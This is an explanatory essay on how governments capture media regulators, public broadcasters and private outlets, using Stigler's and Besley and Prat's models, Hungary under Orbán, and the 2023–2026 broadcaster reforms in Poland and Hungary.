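# Restoring captured media and regulators, and what AI changes

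## What capture and restoration mean

At 4 p.m. on 7 July 2026, M1, the news channel of Hungary's public television, stopped its programmes and showed white text on a black screen: "Public media should not lie. We are sorry for doing it for so long." Films came back within four hours, according to DW's *Hungary public media reform begins with black screen apology* (2026), but the news bulletins stayed off the air for 44 days, according to Il Post's *La tv pubblica ungherese ha ripreso a trasmettere i telegiornali* (2026). Prime Minister Péter Magyar, whose Tisza Party had defeated Viktor Orbán in April after Orbán's sixteen years in office, called the suspension the end of propaganda. Orbán called it "a new step in the Tisza Party's tyranny".

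Governments that weaken democracy often take over the bodies that tell citizens what is happening, which is called capture. Later governments sometimes try to make those bodies independent again, and this attempt is called restoration.

People rely on four main kinds of information institution for facts about public life. A public broadcaster is a publicly owned television, radio or news service with a legal duty to serve the whole public. A private news outlet answers to its owner, who may want profit, influence or both. A media regulator licenses and fines broadcasters, and in some countries it also appoints the public broadcaster's managers. A statistical office measures prices, employment and population and publishes the results. Few people read its releases, but journalists depend on them heavily because a newsroom cannot measure something like national inflation itself.

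### From captured regulators to captured media

An institution is captured when the interest it should report on or oversee controls it, while its outward form stays in place. The idea comes from economics. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Many economists at the time believed instead that governments regulate to protect the public.

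Stigler starts from the fact that only the state has the power to coerce. An industry can use that power in four ways: through subsidies, limits on new competitors, curbs on rival products, and officially enforced prices. Cash subsidies are usually the least attractive because every newcomer claims a share, so an industry with enough political strength asks for control over entry instead. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost the public $5 billion or more a year. By his figures, half that sum in cash would have pleased the industry just as well, except that existing refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery. Voters tolerate such arrangements because each loses too little to have much reason to study them, while the firms have a lot at stake and can give parties money and campaign help.

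Stigler also tested the idea on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s, when trucks were beginning to take freight from the railways. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and tighter where rail journeys were short, which is where trucks compete best. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, object that thinly populated states have both long rail journeys and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger, so a regulator who cared only about the public might have set much the same limits. Stigler also did not foresee that the United States would deregulate airlines, trucking and natural gas within about a decade. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, though it has been associated with the article ever since.

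Near the end of his article, Stigler makes a point about undoing capture that still holds despite these objections. Critics often scolded the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that regulated the railways, for serving the railways. Stigler thought it useless to preach to the commissioners or the people who appointed them. He argued that getting a different commission would require changing its political support and rewarding commissioners for something other than their services to the carriers.

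The term "capture" can also apply to the media, because if part of their job is to oversee those in power, they can end up serving the people they oversee. Schiffrin (2017) uses the term this way in her *Introduction* to the essay collection *In the Service of Power*. Besley and Prat (2006) had already modelled a mechanism in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*. In their model, a bad incumbent wants to hide a damaging story before an election, and all *n* outlets have it. An outlet that prints the story while the others keep quiet wins the whole audience, worth *a*. To silence them all, the incumbent must therefore pay each outlet as if it were the only one in the country. Favours are an inefficient way to pay, so the incumbent spends τ for every unit of benefit that reaches an outlet. Silencing every outlet costs *n* × τ × *a*, and the incumbent does so when that is less than *r*, the value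 of staying in office. If *r* is 100, *a* is 10 and τ is 2, each outlet costs 20, so the incumbent can afford to silence four outlets but not six.

The model also predicts that capture makes changes of government rarer, because voters fail to recognise bad politicians. Hungary fits this poorly. According to *Hungary* (2026), a country report from the Reuters Institute at Oxford, the Orbán government controlled over 80% of the media, yet voters removed it in a landslide. A simplification in the model may explain part of the gap. In its basic version, one honest outlet is enough to inform everybody. Several independent Hungarian outlets survived on readers' donations and subscriptions, and the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, reached voters through social media, so Orbán may have controlled most of the media but not enough to keep voters uninformed.

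### Neither censorship nor ordinary bias

Under censorship, a censor marks up copy in red ink, as Columbia Journalism Review pictures it, or the government shuts the paper down. Under capture, the paper keeps publishing. *The Architecture of Media Capture* (Dragomir, 2026) describes captured systems that look pluralistic because dozens or even hundreds of outlets still operate, while the government exerts influence through regulators, public broadcasters, state money and friendly owners.

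Some writers define capture more broadly. Stiglitz (2017), in *Toward a taxonomy of media capture*, counts censorship as one of four forms, alongside ownership, financial incentives and "cognitive capture", in which journalists come to see the world as the people they cover do. The narrower sense, which excludes censorship, is probably more useful for anyone trying to reverse the damage, because a new government can end censorship by repealing an order, but with capture there may be no order to repeal. Hungarian law required balanced reporting on public television throughout the Orbán years. Yet an analysis cited by the Reuters Institute found that opposition politicians got less than 5% of the airtime in public television's prime-time news from February to December 2025, and Magyar appeared there mostly in a bad light.

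Partisan bias is harder to separate from capture, since a biased bulletin and a captured one may look identical on a given evening. A newspaper with a conservative editor and conservative readers will tend to favour a conservative government, and there is nothing sinister in that. The political scientist Alina Mungiu-Pippidi, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, reserves the term "capture" for media under the control of governments or of "vested interests networked with politics". In Besley and Prat's model, an outlet has two sources of income, its audience and its dealings with the government, so one way to apply the distinction is to ask what a paper would lose by turning on the government. If it would lose some readers, it is biased, but the word "capture" starts to fit if it would lose its licence or state advertising, or if its owner would lose a road-building contract.

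They give the example of the FIAT group, a carmaker with an obvious interest in import restrictions and new roads, which until 2003 controlled two of Italy's three top national newspapers. Both papers had a reputation for being friendly to the government, or at least unadversarial, whichever party was in office. Newspapers that support a government out of conviction don't usually switch sides when the government changes, so the pattern suggests dependence. But steady loyalty to one party doesn't rule out capture. An outlet owned by one party's businessmen may stay loyal to that party after it loses, and then the only way to distinguish capture from conviction is to examine the outlet's finances.

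### Three tests of restoration

Restoration means returning a captured institution to independence, and its success is judged by how the institution treats the new government as well as the old one. Much of the confusion in this field arises because an institution's leadership, rules and conduct can change separately. Reformers can replace the people who run it, or change the rules on who appoints, pays and dismisses them. A change in conduct shows only when the institution has to do something the current government would rather it did not.

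The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press-freedom organisation, raised all three points about Hungary in *Hungary’s initial media reforms are promising but lasting safeguards still needed* (2026). When the government removed the president of the media regulator on 1 July, CPJ called the step significant but wrote that replacing people does not by itself make a regulator independent. It asked for rules strong enough to protect the press from any future government, and for public media that can work fairly even when those in power dislike the journalism.

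An invented case shows how the tests can give different results. The country of Arvenia elects a reformer. In her first week she dismisses the head of public television and thirty editors who had spent years reading out ministry press releases. She hires respected journalists, several of whom the old management had fired. But the old law is still in force, and under it the culture minister appoints the director for a year at a time. In the autumn a newspaper finds that the health minister's brother has been selling ventilators to the state. Public television covers the story a day late, places it after a report on a former minister's trial, and gives it forty seconds, most of them the minister's denial. No official has called the newsroom, but everyone there knows that the director's contract is up for renewal in December, and quite a few feel that the new government deserves a chance.

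Arvenia's television easily passes the test of people but fails the test of conduct. The unreformed rules explain much of the failure, much as Stigler would have expected, but not all of it. Better rules would have protected the director, but they would not have ended the newsroom's sympathy for the government.

Poland is a milder and messier real case. Anna Wójcik's *Learning from Poland’s Imperfect Reform* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) recounts how the government that took office in December 2023 replaced the managers of public television, public radio and the state news agency at once. It did not publish a draft media law until almost two years later, and parliament had still not scheduled it by June 2026. Politicians from the governing party now get by far the largest share of airtime on public television, and critics complain that some programmes go easy on the government. Wójcik says none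 of this is comparable with the propaganda of 2015 to 2023, and she finds that the news agency works independently. Public television and the news agency have therefore behaved differently after the same reform, with the same law missing.

The airtime figure also needs to be interpreted carefully. Ministers make more news than their opponents in any country, so a large share for the governing party proves little by itself. A fair comparison would take the same programme under both governments and look at tone as well as minutes. It would also have to wait until the new government has faced embarrassing stories, because only then can anyone observe how the newsroom treats them.

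### Entrenchment, recapture and where repair should begin

Restoration can go wrong in two ways that call for different remedies. The first is entrenchment, the arrangements that keep capture in place after the people who made it leave office. Wójcik uses the term "autocratic enclaves" for officials from the old order who stay in state institutions and obstruct or delay reform. In Poland, the previous ruling party's appointees filled both media regulators and tried to block the changes at public television. One regulator's chair had a term running to 2028, five years after his party lost the election. Private owners can stay even longer because, as Schiffrin notes in summarising the economist Maria Petrova, voters can remove politicians from office but cannot remove the rich.

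Recapture is a later failure, in which an institution regains its independence and then loses it, either to the government that restored it or to a subsequent one. Arvenia's television does not qualify, because it passed from one controller to another without a period of independence. Poland votes again in 2027. If the former ruling party returned to power before a new media law passed, public television would lack the legal protection that the reformers had promised.

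The remedies for entrenchment and recapture conflict. A reformer wants the power to remove entrenched officials quickly, whatever their terms of office, but should also want terms that no government can cut short, to prevent recapture. On 23 June 2026, Hungary's parliament passed a law that ended the mandates of the leaders of the public media and the regulator. CPJ welcomed the break with the old system but criticised the lack of meaningful public consultation beforehand. A future majority could pass a similar law to remove the new leaders.

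This leaves the questions of what has made capture last where it has, and whether artificial intelligence would make it more or less durable. The second has no obvious answer, and Besley and Prat's arithmetic suggests why. If AI makes loyal news and propaganda cheap to produce, a government can fill more of the media space for less money. If it also makes independent outlets cheap to run, there will be more of them, and each one adds to what the government must pay to silence the press. Orbán's side lost the 2026 election after using AI-generated videos against Magyar on a large scale, the Reuters Institute reports. Capture might also extend to chatbots, since people who ask them about the news are relying on a new kind of information institution.

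The legal scholars Tom Ginsburg and Aziz Huq, who call the rebuilding of a damaged democracy "front-sliding", argue that reformers should start by protecting the institutions that still produce neutral, reliable information, because the other means of correction depend on broadly shared facts. They include courts, universities and census offices among these institutions. Voters who cannot trust anything they hear about a minister can neither punish a corrupt one nor credit an honest one, so elections correct very little. Election administration belongs in the same first stage, because once a ruling party controls the vote count there is little hope of reversing the damage.

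In their scheme, reformers only then restore the other knowledge institutions that the old rulers captured, such as anti-corruption bodies. They punish those responsible last. Prosecuting a politician who still has a large following can strengthen his claim to be a victim, and a later autocrat can use the same legal tools against opponents.

The first stage is strictly speaking about preservation, and it assumes that some of the institutions are still honest. Ginsburg and Huq concede that some of these institutions may be captured in any given country, and that in Venezuela all of them are. In a country like that, the advice has to be to repair them instead. Wójcik, in Verfassungsblog, adds a more political reason to act quickly. The defeated party is typically the largest opposition force and keeps the media networks it built in office, so whoever wins the public argument over the repairs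 may well win the next election.

Ginsburg and Huq had few cases to work from and admitted that their account was partly speculative. They also saw that reforming some institutions but not others can look a lot like capture from the outside. Their ordering makes this problem worse because it starts with information, where reform is most open to that charge. A new government's first visible act may be to replace the head of television news, which is often what the previous government did first too.

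## How governments capture media and regulators

A government can seek friendly coverage without employing a censor by appointing the regulator, taking over the public broadcaster, helping friendly businessmen acquire private outlets, and steering state advertising. *Media Capture in Europe* (Dragomir, 2023) divides media capture into the same four components and calls Hungary "a textbook case". Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, used all four methods between 2010 and April 2026.

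### Appointing the regulator

Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in spring 2010 and passed new media laws the same year. The laws created the National Media and Infocommunications Authority, known by its Hungarian initials NMHH. Its five-member Media Council awards radio frequencies, rules on media mergers and enforces content rules. *Media Capture Monitoring Report* (Nemeth, 2025) describes how these officials were appointed. The prime minister proposed the NMHH's president, and the head of state appointed that person for nine years. The same person then became head of the Media Council, subject to a vote in parliament. Parliament elected the other four members by a two-thirds majority, also for nine years.

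A two-thirds rule usually protects the opposition, because a government with an ordinary majority has to bargain for the missing votes. Fidesz had two-thirds of the votes, so it could fill all five seats alone, and a later government with an ordinary majority could not have replaced anyone. When the first terms were running out in 2019, opposition parties tried to put forward candidates, but Fidesz nominated nobody, and the parliamentary committee in charge of nominations could not proceed without its votes. Two months later parliament elected a council made up only of Fidesz's choices. In 2021 the council's president resigned before her term ended, which let Fidesz give her successor a new nine-year term shortly before the 2022 election.

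The 2010 drafts also included very large fines for newsrooms, which alarmed the EU. 444.hu's *The Art of Media War* (2022) argues that the fines were bait, which the government gave up while keeping the provisions that mattered more in the long run. That would have taken a lot of foresight, and the drafters may simply have retreated where the pressure was strongest. Either way, critics won a concession on the fines, but the appointments stayed as they were.

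The council's influence came mainly from its decisions on who could broadcast and which media companies could merge or buy others. According to Mertek, a Hungarian media-monitoring group, 75% of media tenders between 2018 and 2021 went to radio stations that served Fidesz's interests. In 2011 the council refused to let two foreign publishers, Axel Springer and Ringier, merge until they agreed to sell a large part of their holdings, and investors friendly to Fidesz bought much of what was put up for sale. In 2016 the council used a simplified procedure, without examining the effect on pluralism, to approve the purchase of a firm with four local dailies by Mediaworks, a government-aligned company that already had eight. A year later it blocked a merger between the television company RTL and an online publisher.

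An honest regulator might have made any one of these rulings. Ringier owned the big national tabloids and Axel Springer owned many regional dailies, for example, so their merger would have created a very large company. The bias shows only when the decisions are compared, which the council made harder by publishing its rulings without the reasons. Courts offered limited help because a judge could annul a decision and send it back but could not replace it. The council made 917 decisions in 2024, and affected parties brought nine new court cases.

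An owner who needs a broadcast frequency or a merger approval has good reason to keep his newsroom from antagonizing the government. A news website needs neither to start publishing, so the Orbán government had to use other tools against independent sites. Media Pluralism Monitor's *Hungary 2026* (2026) records that in November 2025 the politically controlled Sovereignty Protection Office announced an investigation into possible foreign financing of the news site Telex. The authorities also opened criminal proceedings against the owner of the company that publishes another site, 24.hu.

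### Taking over the public broadcaster

Hungary's 2010 media law moved the money and programme-making of public media into a single fund, the MTVA, under the Media Council's supervision. The broadcaster is formally a separate company, Duna Media Services, which the government created in 2015 by merging public television, public radio and the state news agency. This split helped the government because the law on public service broadcasting, which includes a duty of balance, covers Duna but not the MTVA, which produces the content. The Media Council also ruled on complaints about the MTVA's output. It examined twelve complaints against public media in 2025 up to mid-September and dropped eleven. The other ended in a fine of 100,000 forints, about €250.

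After the 2010 election, managers dismissed more than 1,600 journalists and other media workers in several rounds and hired people closer to the government. People who worked there afterwards have said that editors told reporters which words to use and which subjects to avoid, and that ministry press officers told journalists what a story should stress or omit. In a recording from 2019, an influential editor told staff that the institution did not support the opposition coalition and that anyone who disagreed should resign.

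During the 2022 campaign, public television gave the opposition's candidate for prime minister 300 seconds of live airtime, the amount the law required, and followed it with long extracts from an Orbán speech. The Republikon Institute, a Hungarian think tank, found that opposition politicians got 27% of politicians' airtime on the main evening news from February to July 2025. That is well above the share of under 5% mentioned earlier, so the researchers must have counted different things.

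Controlling public broadcasting is expensive. The MTVA's 2025 budget was 165 billion forints (around €410 million), more than double the 2010 figure. The law also required cable and satellite companies to carry Hungary's public channels free of charge and list them first. Funding and guaranteed carriage could not make viewers believe the bulletins. Only 22% of Hungarians said in 2025 that they trusted most news most of the time, the lowest share in the international survey that the Media Pluralism Monitor cites. That question covers every kind of outlet, so it is weak evidence about public television. Control of the newsroom was also vulnerable to leaks, because a broadcaster needs hundreds of staff and some of them will record what their editors say.

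### Moving private outlets to friendly owners

Until 2015, most of the private media close to Fidesz belonged to Lajos Simicska, Orbán's college roommate, who had run the tax authority for part of Orbán's first term (1998–2002). His business group owned *Magyar Nemzet*, the main right-wing daily, and bought several billboard companies in 2009. In 2011 a close business partner of his acquired *Metropol*, a free newspaper distributed in underground stations. According to 444.hu, the new media rules also helped Simicska gain access to two radio stations and to TV2, one of the two big commercial television channels.

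In February 2015 several leading journalists at *Magyar Nemzet* resigned on the same day, and some of them soon joined the state media. Simicska used obscenities about the prime minister in interviews, and his outlets stopped being friendly to the government. A government that relies on a private owner has no legal claim on his newspapers, and it loses more in a quarrel with him if he owns many of them.

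Orbán's side rebuilt its media holdings under several owners. Each had his own connection to the prime minister, and company records showed no direct business ties between them. Origo, one of the two leading news sites, went to a group connected to a cousin of the central bank's governor. A government commissioner bought TV2. The mayor of the village where Orbán has his weekend home bought a string of local dailies.

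Owners can also close a newspaper. The left-liberal daily *Népszabadság* shut down in 2016, and DW counts it among the titles that companies owned by government-aligned oligarchs bought and then closed. Closing a newspaper permanently removes a critic for a one-off price, though it gives the owner no friendly coverage.

On 28 November 2018, businessmen close to Orbán donated their media companies to a new body, the Central European Press and Media Foundation (KESMA). Nemeth's report gives the usual count of 476 outlets, while DW writes "over 476". This count doesn't measure readership, but KESMA took in nearly all of the private pro-government media. The Media Council and the competition authority should have reviewed a concentration on that scale, but the government kept both from investigating by declaring the transaction to be of national strategic importance. Seven years earlier, the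 council had objected to a merger between Axel Springer and Ringier because it would reduce the diversity of news.

Businessmen rarely give away companies, so the donors may have thought of the outlets as only nominally theirs or expected to earn the money back elsewhere. The foundation had an advantage for Orbán because, unlike Simicska's media companies, it has no owner who can fall out with the prime minister. Private purchases also continued. In October 2025, less than six months before the election, the pro-government group Indamedia bought most of Ringier's Hungarian business, including *Blikk*, the country's most popular tabloid.

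Buying an outlet does not bring its readers along, and new outlets can start. In October 2025, a mission by the partners of the Council of Europe's platform for the safety of journalists found that readers rallied behind independent outlets that came under attack, but it called these outlets' foothold "extremely fragile". Independent local reporting had almost disappeared.

### Steering state advertising

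Hungary's national lottery, tourism company, utilities and ministries all buy advertising, and at times they have accounted for over 30% of the market. The National Communications Office coordinated this spending from 2014, and from 2018 it contracted with only one group of companies, which had close ties to Fidesz.

Mertek's *Censorship without censors captured media* (2014) compared who received the state sector's advertising money in 2008, under a left-wing government, and in 2012. *Metropol* received 12.8% of the newspaper advertising in 2008 and 49% in 2012. In radio, the biggest recipient in 2008 was Sláger, with 31.3%. In 2012 it was Class FM, one of the stations Simicska had gained access to, with 57.7%. The top recipient's share grew in all six sectors, from magazines to billboards, and the top recipient changed in five of them.

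State advertising became the main income of friendly outlets. Some in the KESMA group drew up to 75 or 80% of their revenue from the state, so they could carry on with few readers. In a 2025 complaint to the European Commission, two Hungarian media companies estimated that pro-government media had received about €1.1 billion in this way between 2015 and 2023. Many private companies also avoided critical outlets and advertised in friendly ones to stay on good terms with the ministries. According to Nemeth, the state also advertised in some critical outlets to make them dependent and then less critical. In *State advertising as an instrument of transformation of the media market*, Bátorfy and Urbán (2020) therefore see this spending as more than a reward for good coverage, because it determines which kinds of outlet can survive.

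State advertising keeps an outlet loyal only while the money lasts, and it has less influence over outlets whose readers pay. It also did not win the 2026 election for Hungary's government. Transitions' *Diminishing returns on media capture* calls Hungary "the most expensive experiment in media capture in EU history" and lists among the reasons for its failure economic mismanagement and corruption, which voters can notice without a newspaper.

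### What silence costs

In Besley and Prat's model, such spending is worthwhile for a government as long as *n* × τ × *a* is no more than *r*, where *n* is the number of outlets, τ is the cost of passing one unit of benefit to an outlet, *a* is the value of the story's audience, and *r* is the value of staying in office.

Suppose four outlets could each print a story worth 10 in total, and the government must spend 1.5 for every 1 an outlet receives (τ = 1.5). If all four print the story, each earns only 2.5. But the government must offer each outlet 10 to keep it quiet, because an outlet that refused while the others accepted would earn the full 10 alone. Silencing one outlet therefore costs the government 15, and silencing all four costs 60. A government that values holding office at 50 will not pay, and the public hears the story.

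If two of the outlets merge, the audience is still worth 10, but the government has only three owners to pay, which costs 45. It pays them, and the story isn't published.

Nobody had to threaten a journalist, and the only thing that changed was a merger that a regulator could wave through.

Each of the levers affects a term of the formula. A regulator can reduce *n*, the number of outlets, through mergers and licences. The form of ownership affects τ, the difficulty of paying outlets off. Besley and Prat expect τ to be lowest for state-owned media without real safeguards, fairly low for owners with other businesses that the government can help, and highest for companies with many small shareholders. Foreign owners should also be harder to buy off. Governments can pay outlets through state advertising or in other ways. In Peru under Alberto Fujimori, the intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos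 paid in cash and kept records, and the sums that went to the media were about a hundred times those that went to judges and politicians. The difference is roughly what one would expect if any single television channel could have broken the story.

The number of outlets also depends on the cost of starting one. Let *c* be that cost and *q* the chance that a bad government produces a story that can be proved. A newcomer who expects to share the audience equally with the other outlets will enter as long as *q* × *a* / *n* is at least *c*. With *q* at one half and *c* at 1, five outlets open, which is too many for the government in the example to buy. If the regulator raises *c* to 2 by making entry harder, a free market would support only two outlets, and the government can afford to buy both. A third outlet then opens because it expects to be paid for its silence. A captured market can therefore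 have more outlets than a free one, with some that exist only for the payments.

Besley and Prat offer loose evidence from 88 countries. Where the state held at least 30% of the market among the leading newspapers, the head of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, against 5.2 years elsewhere. Corruption was also worse, by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 6. They don't claim causation, and it could run the other way, since leaders who stay in power longer have more time to acquire newspapers.

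The model leaves out several things that mattered in Hungary. Its government can offer money but cannot threaten, whereas a fine or a criminal case can make silence cheaper than τ × *a*. Its media can hide news but cannot invent it, whereas Hungarian public television did both. An extension of the model predicts that governments will buy only the outlets able to investigate, because the others have no damaging stories to withhold. KESMA's collection of small local titles doesn't fit that prediction, and was probably meant to repeat the government's message as much as to hide scandals.

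Owners' political beliefs also matter. The government doesn't have to pay an owner who already supports it, so if one of the four outlets in the example belongs to a supporter, the bill falls to 45 without any merger. If one owner would never take the money, paying the others is pointless, because in the basic model a single honest outlet informs everybody.

That last assumption depends on readers going wherever the news is. In earlier work on Hungary, the Reuters Institute described a polarised audience drawn to brands that match its politics. If readers stick to those brands, an outlet that breaks a story reaches only its own followers, many of whom already oppose the government. Silencing it is then hardly worth the money, which may be why Orbán's government tolerated critical websites for so long.

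The effect of a rich advertising market is less certain than the formula implies. A higher *a* makes an outlet's silence more expensive to buy, which should protect the press. *Government Control of the Media* (Gehlbach and Sonin, 2014) uses a competing model and finds that a large advertising market does reduce bias, but also makes nationalizing private outlets more attractive. Its case study is post-communist Russia.

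### Whether the money changes the news

It is hard to prove that government advertising buys coverage. Di Tella and Franceschelli (2011), in *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals*, studied the front pages of Argentina's four main newspapers from 1998 to 2007. When a newspaper's monthly government advertising rose by one standard deviation, its coverage of scandals that month fell by 0.23 of a front page. But the advertising may not have caused the drop. Scandals sell newspapers, so private advertisers may have bought more space in months with more scandal coverage, leaving less for the government.

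*Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2017), a working paper, compares monthly advertising in Hungary from 1994 to 2016 by the 500 largest private advertisers and the 200 largest state-owned ones. If state firms were simply following readers, their spending should have moved with that of private firms, which tracked circulation closely. State firms also tracked circulation under left-wing governments, but under right-wing ones they moved 37 percentage points more of their spending from *Népszabadság* to *Magyar Nemzet*. By 2014, two years before *Népszabadság* closed, *Magyar Nemzet* was getting 91% of what state firms spent in the two papers.

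State firms might have wanted to reach conservative readers, so the working paper looks at cases where the owner changed but the audience did not. In the month when Simicska's partner bought *Metropol*, its share of state firms' newspaper advertising jumped from 20% to 50%, while private firms barely reacted. Its readers in the underground were presumably the same as the month before. Shared values don't explain the pattern either, because it also appears on billboards, which have no editorial line. The billboard companies that Simicska bought in 2009 had received less than 30% of state firms' billboard advertising, and their share rose above 80% after Orbán won in 2010. Within months of Simicska's quarrel with Orbán in February 2015, state firms cut the share of their print advertising that went to Simicska's two newspapers from over 60% to under 20%.

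To measure the other half of the exchange, Szeidl and Szucs listed corruption scandals, chose keywords for each, and calculated the share of a newspaper's online articles that mentioned at least one. Before the quarrel, *Magyar Nemzet* covered scandals slightly less than *Magyar Hírlap*, a right-wing daily unconnected to Simicska. Afterwards its share rose by 1.25 percentage points relative to *Magyar Hírlap*, so that it covered scandals about 70% more than that paper did. Origo's coverage of scandals fell relative to that of its main competitor, Index, by half a percentage point after a change of editor in 2014 and by 1.65 points after the sale in 2016. State advertising on Origo rose both times, and much more after the sale.

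These are small shares of a newspaper's coverage, about one article in a hundred, though few articles in any newspaper are about corruption. The *Magyar Nemzet* result is also hard to interpret because Simicska was furious with Orbán and might have printed more scandals even if the advertising had continued. At Origo, the new owners may have liked the government anyway. Szeidl and Szucs (2021), the version published in *Econometrica*, addresses this problem by estimating a model from changes in coverage under the same owner. It finds that both the owners' views and the exchange of favours mattered.

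The working paper also gives a value for τ. Advertising in the wrong places wastes money, and Szeidl and Szucs estimate that a dollar of advertising for a friendly outlet cost the Hungarian government about 1.9 dollars. At that rate, three outlets in the example above would cost 57, so the government, with 50 to spend, would need a second merger.

Their simulations also suggest that state advertising shifts media ownership toward the government's supporters over time, because it makes a media company more profitable for them than for other investors. The researchers expect rules on government advertising to reduce capture significantly. In the short run, though, an owner chosen for his loyalty would still hold the newspaper after the payments stopped, and he might keep printing the same things at a loss.

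## Rebuilding public broadcasters

A new government can change public television faster than it can change a private newspaper, because the state already owns the broadcaster. But the old government has usually chosen the people who hire the broadcaster's managers. Poland's reformers bypassed those appointees in December 2023, and Hungary's reformers ended the mandates of such appointees by law in June 2026. In South Korea, successive governments have replaced the heads of the broadcasters, and in 2025 parliament passed laws meant to end this practice.

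### Poland: company law, then liquidation

When Donald Tusk's coalition took office, the National Media Council had the power to appoint and dismiss the boards of Telewizja Polska (TVP), Polish Radio and the Polish Press Agency (PAP). The previous ruling party, Law and Justice (PiS), had created the council in 2016. Its members may be sitting politicians, and the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, elects three of the five, so a party that controls the Sejm also controls the council. The constitution entrusts the public interest in broadcasting to a different body, the National Broadcasting Council (KRRiT). In December 2016 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that PiS had violated the constitution by excluding KRRiT from choosing the boards. Horonziak's *State of public service broadcasting in Poland* reports that the government never carried out the ruling.

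On 19 December 2023, within a week of the change of government, the Sejm adopted a resolution on restoring impartial public media. A resolution cannot change the law. The same day the culture minister, Bartłomiej Sienkiewicz, dismissed the boards of the public media companies, citing the Commercial Companies Code, which lets a company's owner replace its managers. The state was the sole owner. PiS members of parliament helped block the new head of TVP's supervisory board when he arrived at the television building. TVP Info, the public news channel, went off the air for the first time in its history.

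President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, called the takeover illegal and vetoed a bill that included money for public media. Sienkiewicz responded by putting all three companies into liquidation, a procedure for winding up a company in which liquidators replace the board. He said this would keep the companies operating, which it did, and the liquidators were still running them in July 2026.

By December 2024 the coalition had also gained control of the National Media Council, with a majority friendly to the government and a chairman from Tusk's party. The council repealed its previous members' resolution against the takeover. The coalition still says it wants to abolish the council.

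A law to do that has moved slowly. In August 2025 a new culture minister, Marta Cienkowska, announced that it was ready. The public consultation ran from 8 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, according to CMPF's *Poland 2026* (2026), the Polish chapter of the Media Pluralism Monitor. The bill would close the National Media Council, end the licence fee and change how public media choose their managers. CMPF considers the bill's improvements to public media governance minimal. In June 2026 the minister expected parliament to take it up in the second half of the year. On 29 July the regulator, KRRiT, reported in *The Ongoing Sham Liquidation and Unresolved Problems* (2026) that no draft had reached the Sejm and that Tusk's statements suggested none would soon. If parliament passes the bill, President Karol Nawrocki, who won the 2025 election with PiS's backing, may well veto it.

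The reform therefore replaced personnel but left the rules much as they were, or arguably weaker. A liquidator has no fixed term, and the culture minister acts for the owner. Funding is also insecure. According to KRRiT, public media received 1.2 billion zlotys in ministry subsidies and 291 million from the licence fee in the first half of 2026. About four-fifths of their public funding came from subsidies, which the law permits but does not guarantee.

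### Hungary: a law passed in eleven days

Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, did not need such a workaround because it had a two-thirds majority, which Fidesz had also used to build the old system. Three Tisza members of parliament tabled a 54-page bill on 12 June 2026, and parliament passed it on 23 June. Before the vote, Serdült (2026) pointed out in *Papíron jól néz ki az új közmédia* that the three members had avoided the wider public consultation by submitting the bill as their own motion. Fidesz had done the same with its media laws in 2010.

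The law ended the old managers' mandates and broke up the MTVA, the fund that had produced the programmes. It separated the news agency, MTI, from the broadcaster, now called MRTV, and promised public media multi-year funding. It gave the owner's rights to a new Independent Public Media Board. The governing party nominates three of the board's nine members, the opposition three, and professional media organisations the other three, so on paper no party can control it alone.

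Filling the seats went less smoothly. The law gave the choice among the professional organisations' candidates to the Public Service Council, a body left over from the Orbán years. According to Népszava's *Megvan a három személy* (2026), the council turned away four candidates, heard eleven on 19 August and picked three by simple majority. In *Érdemi vezetői tapasztalat nélküli jelölteknek kellene őrködniük a közmédia felett*, Kolozsi (2026) objected that a body without professional standing had chosen the profession's representatives, and that the candidates had little management experience.

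Parliament then elected these three and the three Tisza nominees on 8 September, with the media scholar Judit Bayer as president. It elected none of the opposition's nominees. Népszava's *Megválasztották a Független Közmédia Testület szakmai és kormánypárti tagjait* (2026) reports that each of the six received between 134 and 140 votes in favour and between 45 and 52 against. Márk Radnai, a deputy leader of Tisza, said the party could not accept anyone who had taken an active part in the propaganda machine or whose attitude to human dignity and basic rights was in doubt.

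Some of those nominees may well have been unsuitable. But Tisza's members decided which of their opponents' candidates were suitable, so a rule meant to guarantee the opposition three seats gave it none at the outset. By late November the Public Media Board had seven members, so at least two of its nine seats were still empty. Fidesz had also used its majority to keep the opposition off the Media Council in 2019, though by refusing to nominate anyone. A law could instead set the grounds for rejecting a nominee in advance and let a court apply them.

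The board chose MRTV's chief executive far more openly than the old system had. Twenty-seven people applied and the board heard fourteen of them. Pester Lloyd's *Bewerbung des Chefs im Livestream* (2026) described the selection, which the public could watch online, as unusually transparent. The board chose Attila Kert by six votes to one on 21 November. Bicsérdi-Fülöp (2026), in *Kert Attila lesz a közmédia vezetője*, reports that Kert had advised a Tisza-linked working group on media. Bayer said that Kert's explanation had fully reassured the board, and that only systematic cooperation with a party, in a shared interest, would have ruled a candidate out.

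Kert has promised to investigate the old war propaganda and relaunch the news website. His budget falls 43%, from 141 billion forints in 2026 to 80 billion in 2027, and he has said that 500 employees might have to lose their jobs. Much of the old budget paid for things a smaller broadcaster could drop, such as expensive sports rights. But the government set the new budget, and a broadcaster making mass redundancies has reasons to stay on good terms with whoever sets the next one.

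Kert's appointment has no end date (Molnár 2026, *Kert Attila lett a közmédia új vezérigazgatója*). Unlike the director of Arvenia's television in the invented case earlier, he does not face renewal each December. But he has no protected term either, so his security depends on how hard it is to dismiss him. Under the European Media Freedom Act, governments can cut short the term of a public broadcaster's head only in exceptional cases, and they must give reasons that the head can challenge in court. According to IRIS Merlin, the legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory, the European Commission and the board of EU media regulators have not yet assessed how the new Hungarian structures fit these standards.

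Press-freedom groups disagreed mildly about how quickly the law was passed. The International Press Institute (IPI) accepted that there was a case for a fast first law and called this one an effort in the spirit of the rule of law. CPJ was more critical of the lack of consultation. The government opened a consultation in late July, a month after the vote, to collect recommendations for the future chief executive. The commissioner in charge, Judit Grósz, had also promised a comprehensive second bill for the autumn, with a normal public consultation.

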